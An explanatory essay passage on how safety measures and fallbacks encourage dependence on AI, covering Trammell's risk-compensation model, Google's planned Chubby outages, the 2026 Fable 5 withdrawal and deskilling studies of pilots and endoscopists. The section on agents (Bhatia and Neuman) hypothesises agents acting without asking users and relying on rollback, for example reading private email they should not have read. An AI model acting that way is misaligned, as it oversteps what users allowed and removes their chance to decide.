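
In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell worked out what happens when that kind of fear does restrain someone. His model concerns an AI developer whose system might cause an existential catastrophe, but the reasoning applies to anyone weighing a benefit against a disaster. People outside the company do an amount of safety work *S*. The developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*, measured by how much the developer values it if all goes well. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is

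*P* = *e*^(−*C*/*S*)

The probability *P* that things go well is 1 when the AI has no capability. It falls as capability *C* increases and, for any given *C*, rises with safety work *S*. If things go well, the developer gets *C* + *v*, where *v* is how much better life without the AI is than the catastrophe. The developer maximises *P* × (*C* + *v*) by choosing *C* = *S* − *v*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *v*.

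Suppose *v* is 1. With one unit of safety work, the technology is too dangerous to use, so the developer deploys nothing and everyone survives. With two units, *C* is 1 and the chance of survival is 61 per cent. With four units, the developer raises *C* to 3 and the chance of survival falls to 47 per cent, although it would have risen to 78 per cent if *C* had stayed at 1. The safety work makes the world more dangerous even though the developer is fully informed and acts rationally.

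This holds only if there is no limit to how much the developer can gain from more capability. If nothing above *C* = 3 is useful, the developer stays at 3 with eight units of safety work, and survival recovers to 69 per cent. Trammell thinks aviation followed a similar path. Nobody would fly if aircraft crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so making them safe enough to use must at first have increased the number of crashes. Later improvements reduced the danger of each flight, because passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

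Risk compensation can therefore outweigh a safety improvement only if the decision-maker has something to lose and safety concerns are holding activity well below the level it would otherwise reach. Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most cases. In 2024 he thought that safety fears were barely restraining AI developers, but that this could change once systems offered enormous benefits alongside large risks.

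### Agents that can undo their mistakes

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, describe how something similar might happen with AI agents, which do tasks such as booking and paying for things. An agent can estimate how likely an action is to match what the user wanted, then go ahead if the estimate is above a threshold and ask the user if it isn't. Designers can also pair each step with an action that reverses it, such as cancelling a pending charge, and have software run those actions if a later step fails.

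When mistakes are easy to reverse, developers have a reason to lower an agent's confidence threshold for acting without asking, because users dislike interruptions. The agent then guesses more often and makes more mistakes, relying on automatic rollback to undo them. Bhatia and Neuman call this a moral hazard, the insurance term for when someone protected from the consequences of a risk takes less care to avoid it. A driver who speeds because of a seat belt shares in the danger, but the developer gets a smoother product while others pay for the extra computing and suffer any harm that rollback cannot repair, such as a forfeited deposit or an agent reading a private email it should not have read.

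They present this as a hypothesis and have not measured it in working systems. It matters for human influence because a person makes a small decision each time an agent asks a question, and a lower threshold removes some of those decisions. Some would be no loss, since people who have to confirm everything soon approve requests without reading them.

Bhatia and Neuman still want automatic recovery, but they would make every rollback count permanently against the reputation of the agent that caused it, even if no harm remains. Aviation safety programmes record near misses in much the same way. This would preserve some of the information that a smooth recovery hides. But it would record only failures, so an agent that never needed a rollback could take over any amount of work and keep a perfect record.

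### How much a firm delegates

An example with invented numbers shows how the same logic applies to outages. A firm delegates a share *x* of its work to AI, between 0 and 1, and gains 10*x*. It expects to lose *kx*²/2 to outages, where *k* stands for how harmful they are. A better fallback lowers *k*. Losses grow faster than delegation, as they might if each task handed over also left fewer people able to step in.

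The firm keeps delegating as long as the next bit of work adds more to its gains than to its losses. The extra gain is always 10 and the extra loss is *kx*, so the firm stops at *x* = 10/*k*, or at *x* = 1 if it runs out of work to delegate first.

| *k* | Share delegated | Gain | Expected outage loss | Net benefit to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 12.5 | 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
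| 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Suppose a new fallback lowers *k* from 20 to 12.5. If the firm kept delegating half its work, expected losses would fall from 2.5 to about 1.6. But it now delegates 80% of its work, and expected losses rise to 4. The firm is still better off, so its managers would have no reason to regret the change, but people's share of the work has dropped from a half to a fifth.

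The rise in losses depends on every task being equally valuable to delegate. If the last tasks delegated were worth much less than the first, a better fallback could reduce losses even as delegation grew.

At *k* = 10 the firm has delegated everything, so a further fall to 5 halves its losses without increasing delegation. Resilience therefore entrenches dependence by encouraging more delegation only if fear of outages limits delegation now. But even when a firm has delegated everything, more resilience makes it less likely to take work back. At *k* = 10 it would take back some work if outages became any more costly, whereas at *k* = 5 their cost would have to more than double first.

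A human fallback also lowers *k*, so it can encourage delegation just as a second AI provider can, even though it keeps people on hand who could take the work back.

### What holds firms back now

Surveys of the barriers to AI adoption could help place real firms in the table, but only if they include a separate question about outages. A manager who names "reliability" as a concern may mean that the model gives wrong answers, gives inconsistent answers, or sometimes goes down. Failover helps only with outages. Cost, privacy rules and a lack of suitable work could also keep *x* low, and a better fallback would not remove any of these barriers.

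The survey of British financial firms that Shelby cites suggests that fear of outages hasn't stopped most of them from starting to use AI. But counting the firms that use AI isn't enough either, because a firm that uses it to summarise emails counts the same as one that lets it approve loans, and the second has much more to lose from an outage. It is more useful to ask managers which tasks they would hand over next year if their AI service never went down. If the answer is none, better failover will probably reduce losses without leading the firm to delegate more.

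Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that how much individual users rely on a model depends on how accurate they think it is, how accurate they think they would be themselves, and what is at stake. If firms decide in a similar way, a fallback changes only the stakes. Fear of outages would then probably do little to stop firms using AI to write marketing copy, but would seriously restrain them from using it to run payments or a hospital ward, where an hour's interruption does real damage. Those are also the services for which regulators most want good fallbacks.

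For such services, a limit on delegation can prevent the compensation. Trammell suggests combining safety work with a cap on capability, and the rule for the bank's underwriters in the previous section would work the same way. Suppose a supervisor requires people to do at least a fifth of the work. As *k* falls from 12.5 to 5, delegation stays at 0.8 and expected losses drop from 4 to 1.6. At *k* = 12.5, the rule doesn't affect the firm, which would have chosen 0.8 anyway. At *k* = 10, it reduces the firm's net benefit by 0.2, and at *k* = 5 by 1.1, from 7.5 to 6.4. The firm therefore has more to gain from an exemption as the fallback improves.

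## Planned outages at Google and AI model withdrawals in 2026

A cap on delegation is one way to limit dependence, and planned outages are another. Google's engineers began to switch off one of their own services on purpose because it had become so reliable that other teams no longer prepared for its failure.

### A service that hardly ever failed

Large internet services run on thousands of machines, which often have to agree on which of them is in charge. If two servers act as the master copy of a database, they can overwrite each other's changes. Google built a service called Chubby to prevent this. Burrows (2006) explains in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* that servers try to acquire a lock that only one can hold, and the one that gets it becomes the master. Chubby also stores small files, so the other machines can look up which server is the master.

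Chubby usually runs on five machines, which elect one by majority vote to answer requests. If that machine fails, the others typically elect a replacement within seconds. Before Chubby, some of Google's systems had to wait for a human operator whenever their master failed. Burrows reports that these systems became significantly more available once they no longer needed an operator.

Burrows and his colleagues recorded 61 Chubby outages in a sample covering 700 days of operation. Fifty-two lasted less than 30 seconds, too short to matter much to most programs. Developers got used to this and rarely thought about failure. One team built a system in which hundreds of machines began a recovery procedure lasting tens of minutes every time Chubby elected a new master. Many other developers made their programs crash when Chubby reported a change of master, although the report was meant only to prompt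 a check for missed updates.

Google had three remedies in 2006. Engineers reviewed how each team planned to use Chubby and gave developers ready-made software that shielded their programs from its outages. They also reviewed each outage to make other systems less sensitive to the next one, which could help only if Chubby kept failing.

### Spending the error budget

The global version of Chubby ran on five machines in widely separated parts of the world and almost never failed. Other teams came to assume that it never would. When it did fail, their services failed too, and people outside Google often noticed.

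Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, set a service-level objective for each service, such as the share of time it should be working. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's handbook on site reliability, explains that a target of 100 per cent is unrealistic and would slow new development. Engineers therefore allow an error budget, which is the amount of failure the target permits. Murphy, Beyer and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Site Reliability Engineering* that a 90 per cent target allows 36.5 days of downtime a year. Google's published target for its rented computers was 99.95 per cent, which allows about 65 minutes of downtime a quarter.

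An error budget normally sets a maximum for downtime, but the engineers running the global Chubby also treated it as something close to a minimum. If real failures in a quarter had not brought availability down to the target, they deliberately took the service down. With a budget of 65 minutes and only 5 minutes of real failures, for example, they could have switched it off for most of the remaining hour. Google explains under the heading "Don't overachieve" that users rely on the performance they actually get, whatever the supplier has promised.

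Google planned the outages to expose services that could not cope without Chubby, soon after developers had made them dependent on it. It was not trying to reduce the use of Chubby. A team whose service broke could store a local copy of the information it needed, or have its programs wait and retry, and then go on using Chubby as before. In terms of the flood model, the outages were like small floods let through the levee to keep memories fresh, which led residents to raise their floors but not to move away.

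A bank could run the same exercise by switching off its loan model for an afternoon. If the applications went to a second AI provider, the bank would pass the test without anyone making a lending decision. If they went to loan officers, the bank would find out whether it still had enough of them. The experience of pilots and endoscopists is more informative about whether an occasional afternoon of practice would keep the officers skilled.

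### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 many companies unexpectedly lost access to an AI model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use with strong safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cyber defenders. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Amazon researchers had reported a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of the report.

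Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the order as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order's targets included foreign staff at American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

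Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the consultancy Gartner judged the immediate impact limited because Fable had been available for only three days. But customers had adopted it quickly. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that within four days Fable was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model.

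Vercel runs a gateway, a service that passes requests from companies' software to models from many suppliers. It measures the gateway's traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. This traffic grew by 29 per cent from May to June, even though Fable was unavailable for more than half of June. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026), an analysis of another gateway, OpenRouter, gives weekly figures, including some for Z.ai, a Chinese company that released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June.

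| June 2026 | Total tokens sent to models | Anthropic's share | Z.ai's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% |
| 9–15 (Fable released and withdrawn) | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% |

Total use of AI rose and then levelled off, while Anthropic's share fell by about three percentage points. Anthropic still handled more traffic in the last week of June (about 5.6 trillion tokens) than in the week before Fable's release (about 4.6 trillion). We can't credit all of Z.ai's gain to the withdrawal, because GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8 and many developers would probably have tried it anyway. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's decision, but has since recovered.

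So people on these gateways changed models, and a few changed suppliers, but there is no sign that they used less AI. Gateway customers can switch unusually easily, since that is largely what gateways are for. The totals also wouldn't show whether staff in an office took back some work for three weeks. Gartner expected this to happen in places, and warned managers that where only the most advanced model was good enough, a process might "fail back" to humans instead of moving to a weaker model.

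Most of the advice after the withdrawal was about keeping more AI in reserve. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* concludes that keeping several models on standby is now a matter of survival, and Gartner urged companies to build systems that can work with any model. This resembles Occhiobello's decision to build higher levees after the flood of 1951. But Gartner also told managers to find out which teams had built their work around the lost models and what skills those teams could fall back on.

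### How often AI services go down

Unlike government orders, ordinary outages are common. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026, mostly from suppliers' status pages. It contains 709 disruptions lasting between one hour and a day that affected developers using models from 17 companies. At least one of these companies had such a disruption in about one hour out of every seven. Anthropic had 303, totalling 838 hours, and OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours. Some outages lasted more than a day. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, filed 35 hourly reports in a row during one outage in July 2026, which suggests it lasted about a day and a half.

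These figures make a good case for failover. Anthropic and OpenAI were each disrupted for a little over 5 per cent of the period. If their disruptions were independent, both would have been disrupted at the same time for only about 46 hours in 22 months. A company able to switch between them could then have avoided roughly 95 per cent of the disruption it would have had with either alone.

The true overlap is probably larger, because suppliers share infrastructure. In November 2025 an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted services around the world, including ChatGPT. Wu traced 27 per cent of the AI disruptions with a known cause to problems at an underlying cloud service. But suppliers gave a cause in only about one report in twenty, so that percentage is based on few cases.

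### What people do when the AI stops

Outages also let researchers see what people were using AI for. Earlier studies looked at prices and trading volumes in financial markets during AI outages. Wu points out that total volume cannot show whether traders needed the AI to trade or to write their trading software. Researchers can separate the two uses on public blockchains such as Ethereum, because the same ledger records when someone releases a new trading program and when that program trades.

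Wu studied bots that seek quick profits, for instance by buying a digital token on one exchange and selling it for more on another. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67 per cent of its usual level. It was 66 per cent two days later and appeared to rebound to 123 per cent the day after that, though that increase could be chance. Over the four days, releases were down by about 15 per cent. The same operators kept releasing other kinds of program at close to their normal rate, so the drop was not due to them being away from work.

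Bots that were already running on Ethereum kept trading during AI outages, and trades that exploit price differences ran at 99 per cent of their normal rate. Such bots must act within milliseconds and a language model takes seconds to reply, so it is very unlikely that they were using one. Wu also found fewer forced sales of borrowers' collateral during outages but could not establish why.

Most developers who held back their programs seem to have waited for the AI to return. That is a sensible response to losing a tool for eight hours, and it doesn't show that they could no longer write the code themselves. The ledger also doesn't record who moved to another AI provider. If many did, releases fell even with those developers still using AI.

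Losing an AI tool does not always slow people down much. Wu cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept most of their speed when the assistant went down, apparently because they had learned from it.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 offers an earlier test. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) examined Italian users of GitHub, a code-sharing website, around the time of the ban. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of their output, though they resolved fewer reported bugs and requests. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT, and their improvement was largest two days after the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) notes that the study covered only a short period.

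The two studies are compatible with programmers growing more dependent on AI since 2023, but they don't establish it. ChatGPT was only a few months old when Italy banned it, so few people would have had time to forget how to work without it. However, the studies measured different things in very different groups, ordinary programmers on GitHub and the owners of trading bots.

None of this shows whether people turn to other people when they lose AI, but a small diary study gives some idea. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, who were asked to work for four days without any language model. One content creator said that when she wanted another point of view, she would rather switch from ChatGPT to Grok, a competing model, than ask a person. Others worried about bothering people with easy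 questions. With every model off limits, participants did ask people for help, and two found those people more helpful than the AI.

They also postponed work, gave up on some tasks and accepted lower standards. One student said she would not have joined the study with a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. But several participants felt that the work they did was more their own, and some realised that they had been handing over tasks central to their profession. A study of ten volunteers can't show how common any of this is. It also differs from an ordinary outage, in which one provider fails and the content creator can move to another without needing to talk to anyone.

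### What a second supplier changes

Provider diversity improves a company's outside option, meaning what it can fall back on if it refuses a deal. Suppose a bank saves £10 million a year, before paying for the AI, by using AI instead of loan officers. If only one provider has a suitable model, it can charge almost £10 million a year before the bank would do better to go back to loan officers. If a second provider offers an equally good model for £3 million, the first has to match that price, and the bank keeps £7 million a year.

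The bank is now in a much stronger position against its supplier, but it also has a stronger reason to keep using AI. Going back to loan officers would have cost almost nothing when the bank had one expensive supplier, and would cost £7 million a year now that two suppliers compete. Competition has made the AI cheaper and more dependable, which makes returning to loan officers less attractive.

The loan officers gain nothing from the second supplier, and a threat to strike is less effective once the bank doesn't need them even as a backup. Applicants can get a decision during an outage, but they have no more influence over it than before.

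There is a good argument that competition between suppliers still protects society. If a single company's model decided every loan, job application and benefit claim, its managers could change the terms for everybody, and customers would have no alternative. A government would also struggle to discipline a company whose product it could not do without. In June 2026 American officials were able to take one of the world's most advanced models off the market within hours, and AI use on the two gateways kept growing. Without a substitute, the same order would have done far more damage, and officials might not have dared to give it.

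Competing suppliers thus make it easier to refuse any one of them, but also easier for governments to misuse that power. Anthropic complained that the order did not follow a transparent and fair process, and the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the result de facto licensing. Customers abroad had no vote on it. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source said that such customers would now find it harder to commit to American AI. They could protect themselves by using an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which they can run on their own computers and no supplier can switch off remotely. That would give them more control over the technology, but AI would still do just as much of the work.

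The argument from competition is strongest against the danger that one company becomes too powerful, a danger that also makes financial regulators worry about concentration among suppliers. The argument is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a dominant company and which competition can speed up, as Kulveit and colleagues argue.

How companies diversify their models also matters. Two banks that use the same main model and the same backup are each well protected against an outage, but if one rejects an applicant, the other probably will too.

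A planned outage could test whether people can still take over, but Google's method would need to change. Google ran both Chubby and the programs that relied on it, so it could accept some disruption now to avoid worse later. A company that sells AI to banks would lose customers if it deliberately switched off its model. Even if it did, failover would pass loan applications to a competitor's model within seconds, and the bank would learn only that its failover worked. The bank or its supervisor would have to switch off all the bank's AI models at once to find out whether staff could still do the lending.

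## Pilots and endoscopists as human fallbacks

Many plans for AI outages rely on people as the last fallback. If every model fails, a bank's loan officers take over, much as a pilot takes over from an autopilot. These plans assume that people who have spent years watching a machine do a job can still do it themselves. Researchers have tested this assumption on airline pilots and on endoscopists, the doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. The pilots had kept some skills and apparently lost others, while studies of endoscopists have produced conflicting results.

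### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Engineers automate an industrial plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough, and they leave the rest to the operators. In practice, the operators watch the machine and take over when it fails.

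Someone who runs a plant by hand every day can move it smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth. An expert who spends long enough only watching may become a beginner again. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so he needs more skill than usual. If he is out of practice, he may be unable to tell a fault in the plant from the effects of his own clumsy corrections.

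He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this feel, but an emergency doesn't allow time for that. People also can't solve the problem by watching more closely, because even highly motivated observers lose concentration after about half an hour if little happens on the display. An automatic controller can also hide a slowly developing fault by correcting for it until the fault becomes too large to correct.

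In 1983 many of the people watching automated plants had learned to run them by hand. Bainbridge reports a worry that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. She suggested letting operators control the plant themselves for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was out of the question. Simulators have a limit, since nobody can program a fault that nobody has thought of. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. (Google's planned outages avoided this problem, since they tested software.)

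Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A bank with excellent failover would have to pay loan officers to rehearse for an emergency that it expects will almost never happen.

### What pilots forget

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at NASA and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two still practised at least sometimes with all the aids off.

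The pilots still steered well. Flying by hand, without the display that normally tells them which way to move the controls, they went off course in only 1 of 48 attempts during the arrival. They had more trouble with speed when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, but they made most of those errors with some of the automation still on. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they steered by hand but left the throttle automatic, and only 2 of 32 when they controlled both.

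Navigation went much worse. Casner and colleagues took away the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and works out each step of the route. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more when identifying the point at which they had to give up the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe height. Fifteen could still tune the old radio equipment correctly, but the pilots lost track of where they were and what came next.

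The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures. When an altimeter began to lag, 12 pilots followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although the other altimeters were correct. When every airspeed reading went wrong, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, possibly because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

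Casner and colleagues tested each of their sixteen pilots once and had no earlier scores, so they could not measure any decline directly. They relied partly on a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Those pilots also kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight. Casner's sample was small, but the two studies together make a fairly good case that thinking skills fade faster than hand-eye skills.

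The US Federal Aviation Administration issued safety alerts on manual flying in 2013 (SAFO 13002) and 2017 (SAFO 17007). *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes both as recommending that pilots fly by hand more when their workload is low. Since 2019, a federal rule has also required airlines to give pilots simulator training in flying departures and arrivals by hand and in coping with unreliable airspeed readings.

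On the 2014 evidence, extra hand flying mostly exercises the skills pilots keep best. The simulator training comes closer to exercising the weaker ones, but a pilot who knows the session is about airspeed doesn't have to work out what has failed. Casner and colleagues recommended more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, and thought ordinary computer-based simulators might be enough for it. A bank should choose just as carefully what its loan officers practise. Approving a few easy applications each week will keep them familiar with the forms, but they may still forget how to judge a business whose accounts are inconsistent.

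### Colonoscopies in Poland

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Four Polish clinics introduced such a system at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in about the three months after. They left out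 each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the system arrived so that doctors could get used to it.

The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be small or large. The 19 doctors had been in practice for almost 28 years on average. On days with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was no better than their rate before they had it.

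A clinic that compared only its AI days with its other days would have missed this. It would have seen 25.3 per cent with AI and 22.4 per cent without, and concluded that the AI was helping. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefits of AI for the same reason.

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that people may score lower without a tool simply because they lack a useful aid, not because they have become less skilled. The Polish study largely avoids this problem because it compares unassisted work with earlier unassisted work, but it can't show that the AI caused the drop.

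The most serious objection is that the clinics became much busier. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme and the clinics used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for workload. The detection rate also fell most in the clinics where it had been highest, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period.

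Osmani's distinction affects how quickly a doctor could serve as a fallback. A doctor who has stopped searching the whole screen because the AI usually marks the spot might recover within days, but one who no longer recognises a flat adenoma needs retraining. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) are less worried. They think doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the examination, which is harmful only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong. They want hospitals to schedule work without AI and to measure performance with and without it separately. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials.

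### A different result in Norway

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. In June 2026, a larger study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no evidence of deskilling. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.

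| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures are for adenomas and the Norwegian ones for polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so the levels aren't directly comparable. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had a higher detection rate with AI. After it was removed, their rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate, and the two were almost the same after adjustment for differences between the doctors. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

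Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so any effect on them may have worn off. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never came to rely on the AI, since it hardly changed what they found. The choice of measure may also matter, because the Norwegian one ignores the smallest growths. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the growths the doctors missed may have been mostly small.

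If the effect does wear off, a hospital that loses its AI for a month is in a fairly good position. It would be in a worse one if the AI failed for an afternoon, because the doctors would still have the habits they have when working with AI. Outage plans are mostly written for short failures like this.

### A model of skill and delegation

Park and colleagues, engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, have tried to describe the whole process with two equations. The first gives the rate at which human capability changes:

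*dH/dt* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

*H* is people's capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and *D* is the share of work they delegate to AI, also from 0 to 1. The first half of the equation describes learning, at a speed set by *α*. People learn only from the work they still do themselves, 1 − *D*. They learn slowly when they know very little, and again near mastery, when little (1 − *H*) remains to learn. The constant *ε*, set at 0.01, lets education start people learning again from nothing. The second half describes forgetting, at a speed set by *β*. Forgetting increases with how much skill people have and with the share of work they delegate.

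With Park and colleagues' usual values (*α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.03), someone with a skill level of 0.8 who delegates a tenth of the work gains about 0.007 per time step from practice and loses 0.002, so their skill improves. If they delegate nine tenths, the gain falls to 0.001 and the loss rises to 0.022.

The second equation determines how much people delegate:

*dD/dt* = *D*(1 − *D*)[*γ*(*K* − *H*) + *δD̄*]

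*K* is the AI's capability, on the same scale as *H*. When *K* is higher than *H*, people hand over more work, and *γ* sets how strongly they respond to the gap. *D̄* is the average delegation of everyone else, and *δ* is the pressure to match it. The factor *D*(1 − *D*) makes adoption slow at the start and end and fastest in the middle. The two equations form a loop in which people delegate because the AI is better, get less practice, fall further behind and delegate more.

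Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps. The people began with a capability of about 0.8 and a tenth of their work delegated to an AI. The simulation assumed that the AI failed 5 per cent of the time. People's capability settled at 0.594 when the AI's capability, *K*, was 0.85, but at 0.162 when *K* was 0.90. Park and colleagues call this sudden fall the enrichment paradox, because a small improvement in the AI greatly reduces the capability of the people using it.

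They then held *K* at 0.9 and varied how often the AI failed and how much work people had to do without it.

| Condition at *K* = 0.9 | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| AI never fails | 0.127 |
| AI fails 5% of the time | 0.160 |
| AI fails 25% of the time | 0.346 |
| 20% mandatory practice | 0.305 |
| 40% mandatory practice | 0.528 |

The practice figures also come from runs in which the AI fails 5 per cent of the time. A separate set of runs with those failures but no mandatory practice gave 0.159, almost the same as the second row.

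Park and colleagues' headline result is that practice on 20 per cent of tasks preserves 92 per cent more capability than no practice (0.305 against 0.159). But people began at about 0.8, so with this practice they still lost more than 60 per cent of their skill. This contradicts the introduction's claim that a rule requiring such practice preserves the majority of human capability. Even two days a week without AI leaves people at about half of full capability.

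The table also gives a rough idea of how much failover reduces capability. In Wu's outage registry, Anthropic and OpenAI were each disrupted for a little over 5 per cent of the time. In the model, going from 5 per cent to no failures lowers capability only from 0.160 to 0.127. Occasional outages give people little practice, so perfect failover doesn't remove much. Real outages probably give even less, because the model assumes that people do the work themselves when the AI stops, and most of the developers Wu studied seem to have waited for it to come back.

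### How far to trust it

Nobody has observed the threshold near *K* = 0.85. Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis that follows from their equations. In their simulations, it ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the settings. They estimate the *K* of real AI systems by dividing benchmark scores by those of human experts, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 as early as March 2023. They concede that benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in real work.

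Park and colleagues calculated the forgetting rate *β* for each of the four fields from a single reported decline. Some value of *β* will always fit a single decline, so even four such fits can't show whether skill declines along the assumed curve.

Their use of the aviation evidence is the most doubtful. They report that 38 per cent of pilots failed basic awareness tasks, treat this as a 38 per cent loss of skill in the average pilot, and spread the loss over 240 months. They credit the figure to a different paper by Casner and Schooler, but it matches the 6 pilots out of 16 who flew the wrong heading in the NASA simulator. Nobody had tested those pilots 20 years earlier. Other tasks from the same session would have given very different forgetting rates. Only one pilot in 16 failed to tune the radio beacon, and the same method applied to that task gives a rate about seven times lower.

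The other three rates have problems too. For satellite navigation, Park and colleagues derived a 30 per cent decline from a correlation between use and poorer spatial memory, but a correlation alone doesn't give the size of a loss. For education, they used an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17 per cent lower on an exam without it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note that this result is sensitive to the statistical method because the experiment involved few classes.

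For colonoscopy, they used the Polish drop of about a fifth in 12 weeks. If doctors kept forgetting at that pace, their detection rate would fall by about 65 per cent in a year. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues summarise, found that detection without AI held steady. Doctors in that study may also have been improving with time, which could have hidden some loss, but the steady result is hard to reconcile with a loss that large.

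Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to 15 countries' results from 2003 to 2022 in PISA, an international test of school pupils. The fit is close, but they used internet access in place of delegation to AI and left out the second equation. The threshold comes from the two equations acting together, so the close fit is not evidence for the threshold.

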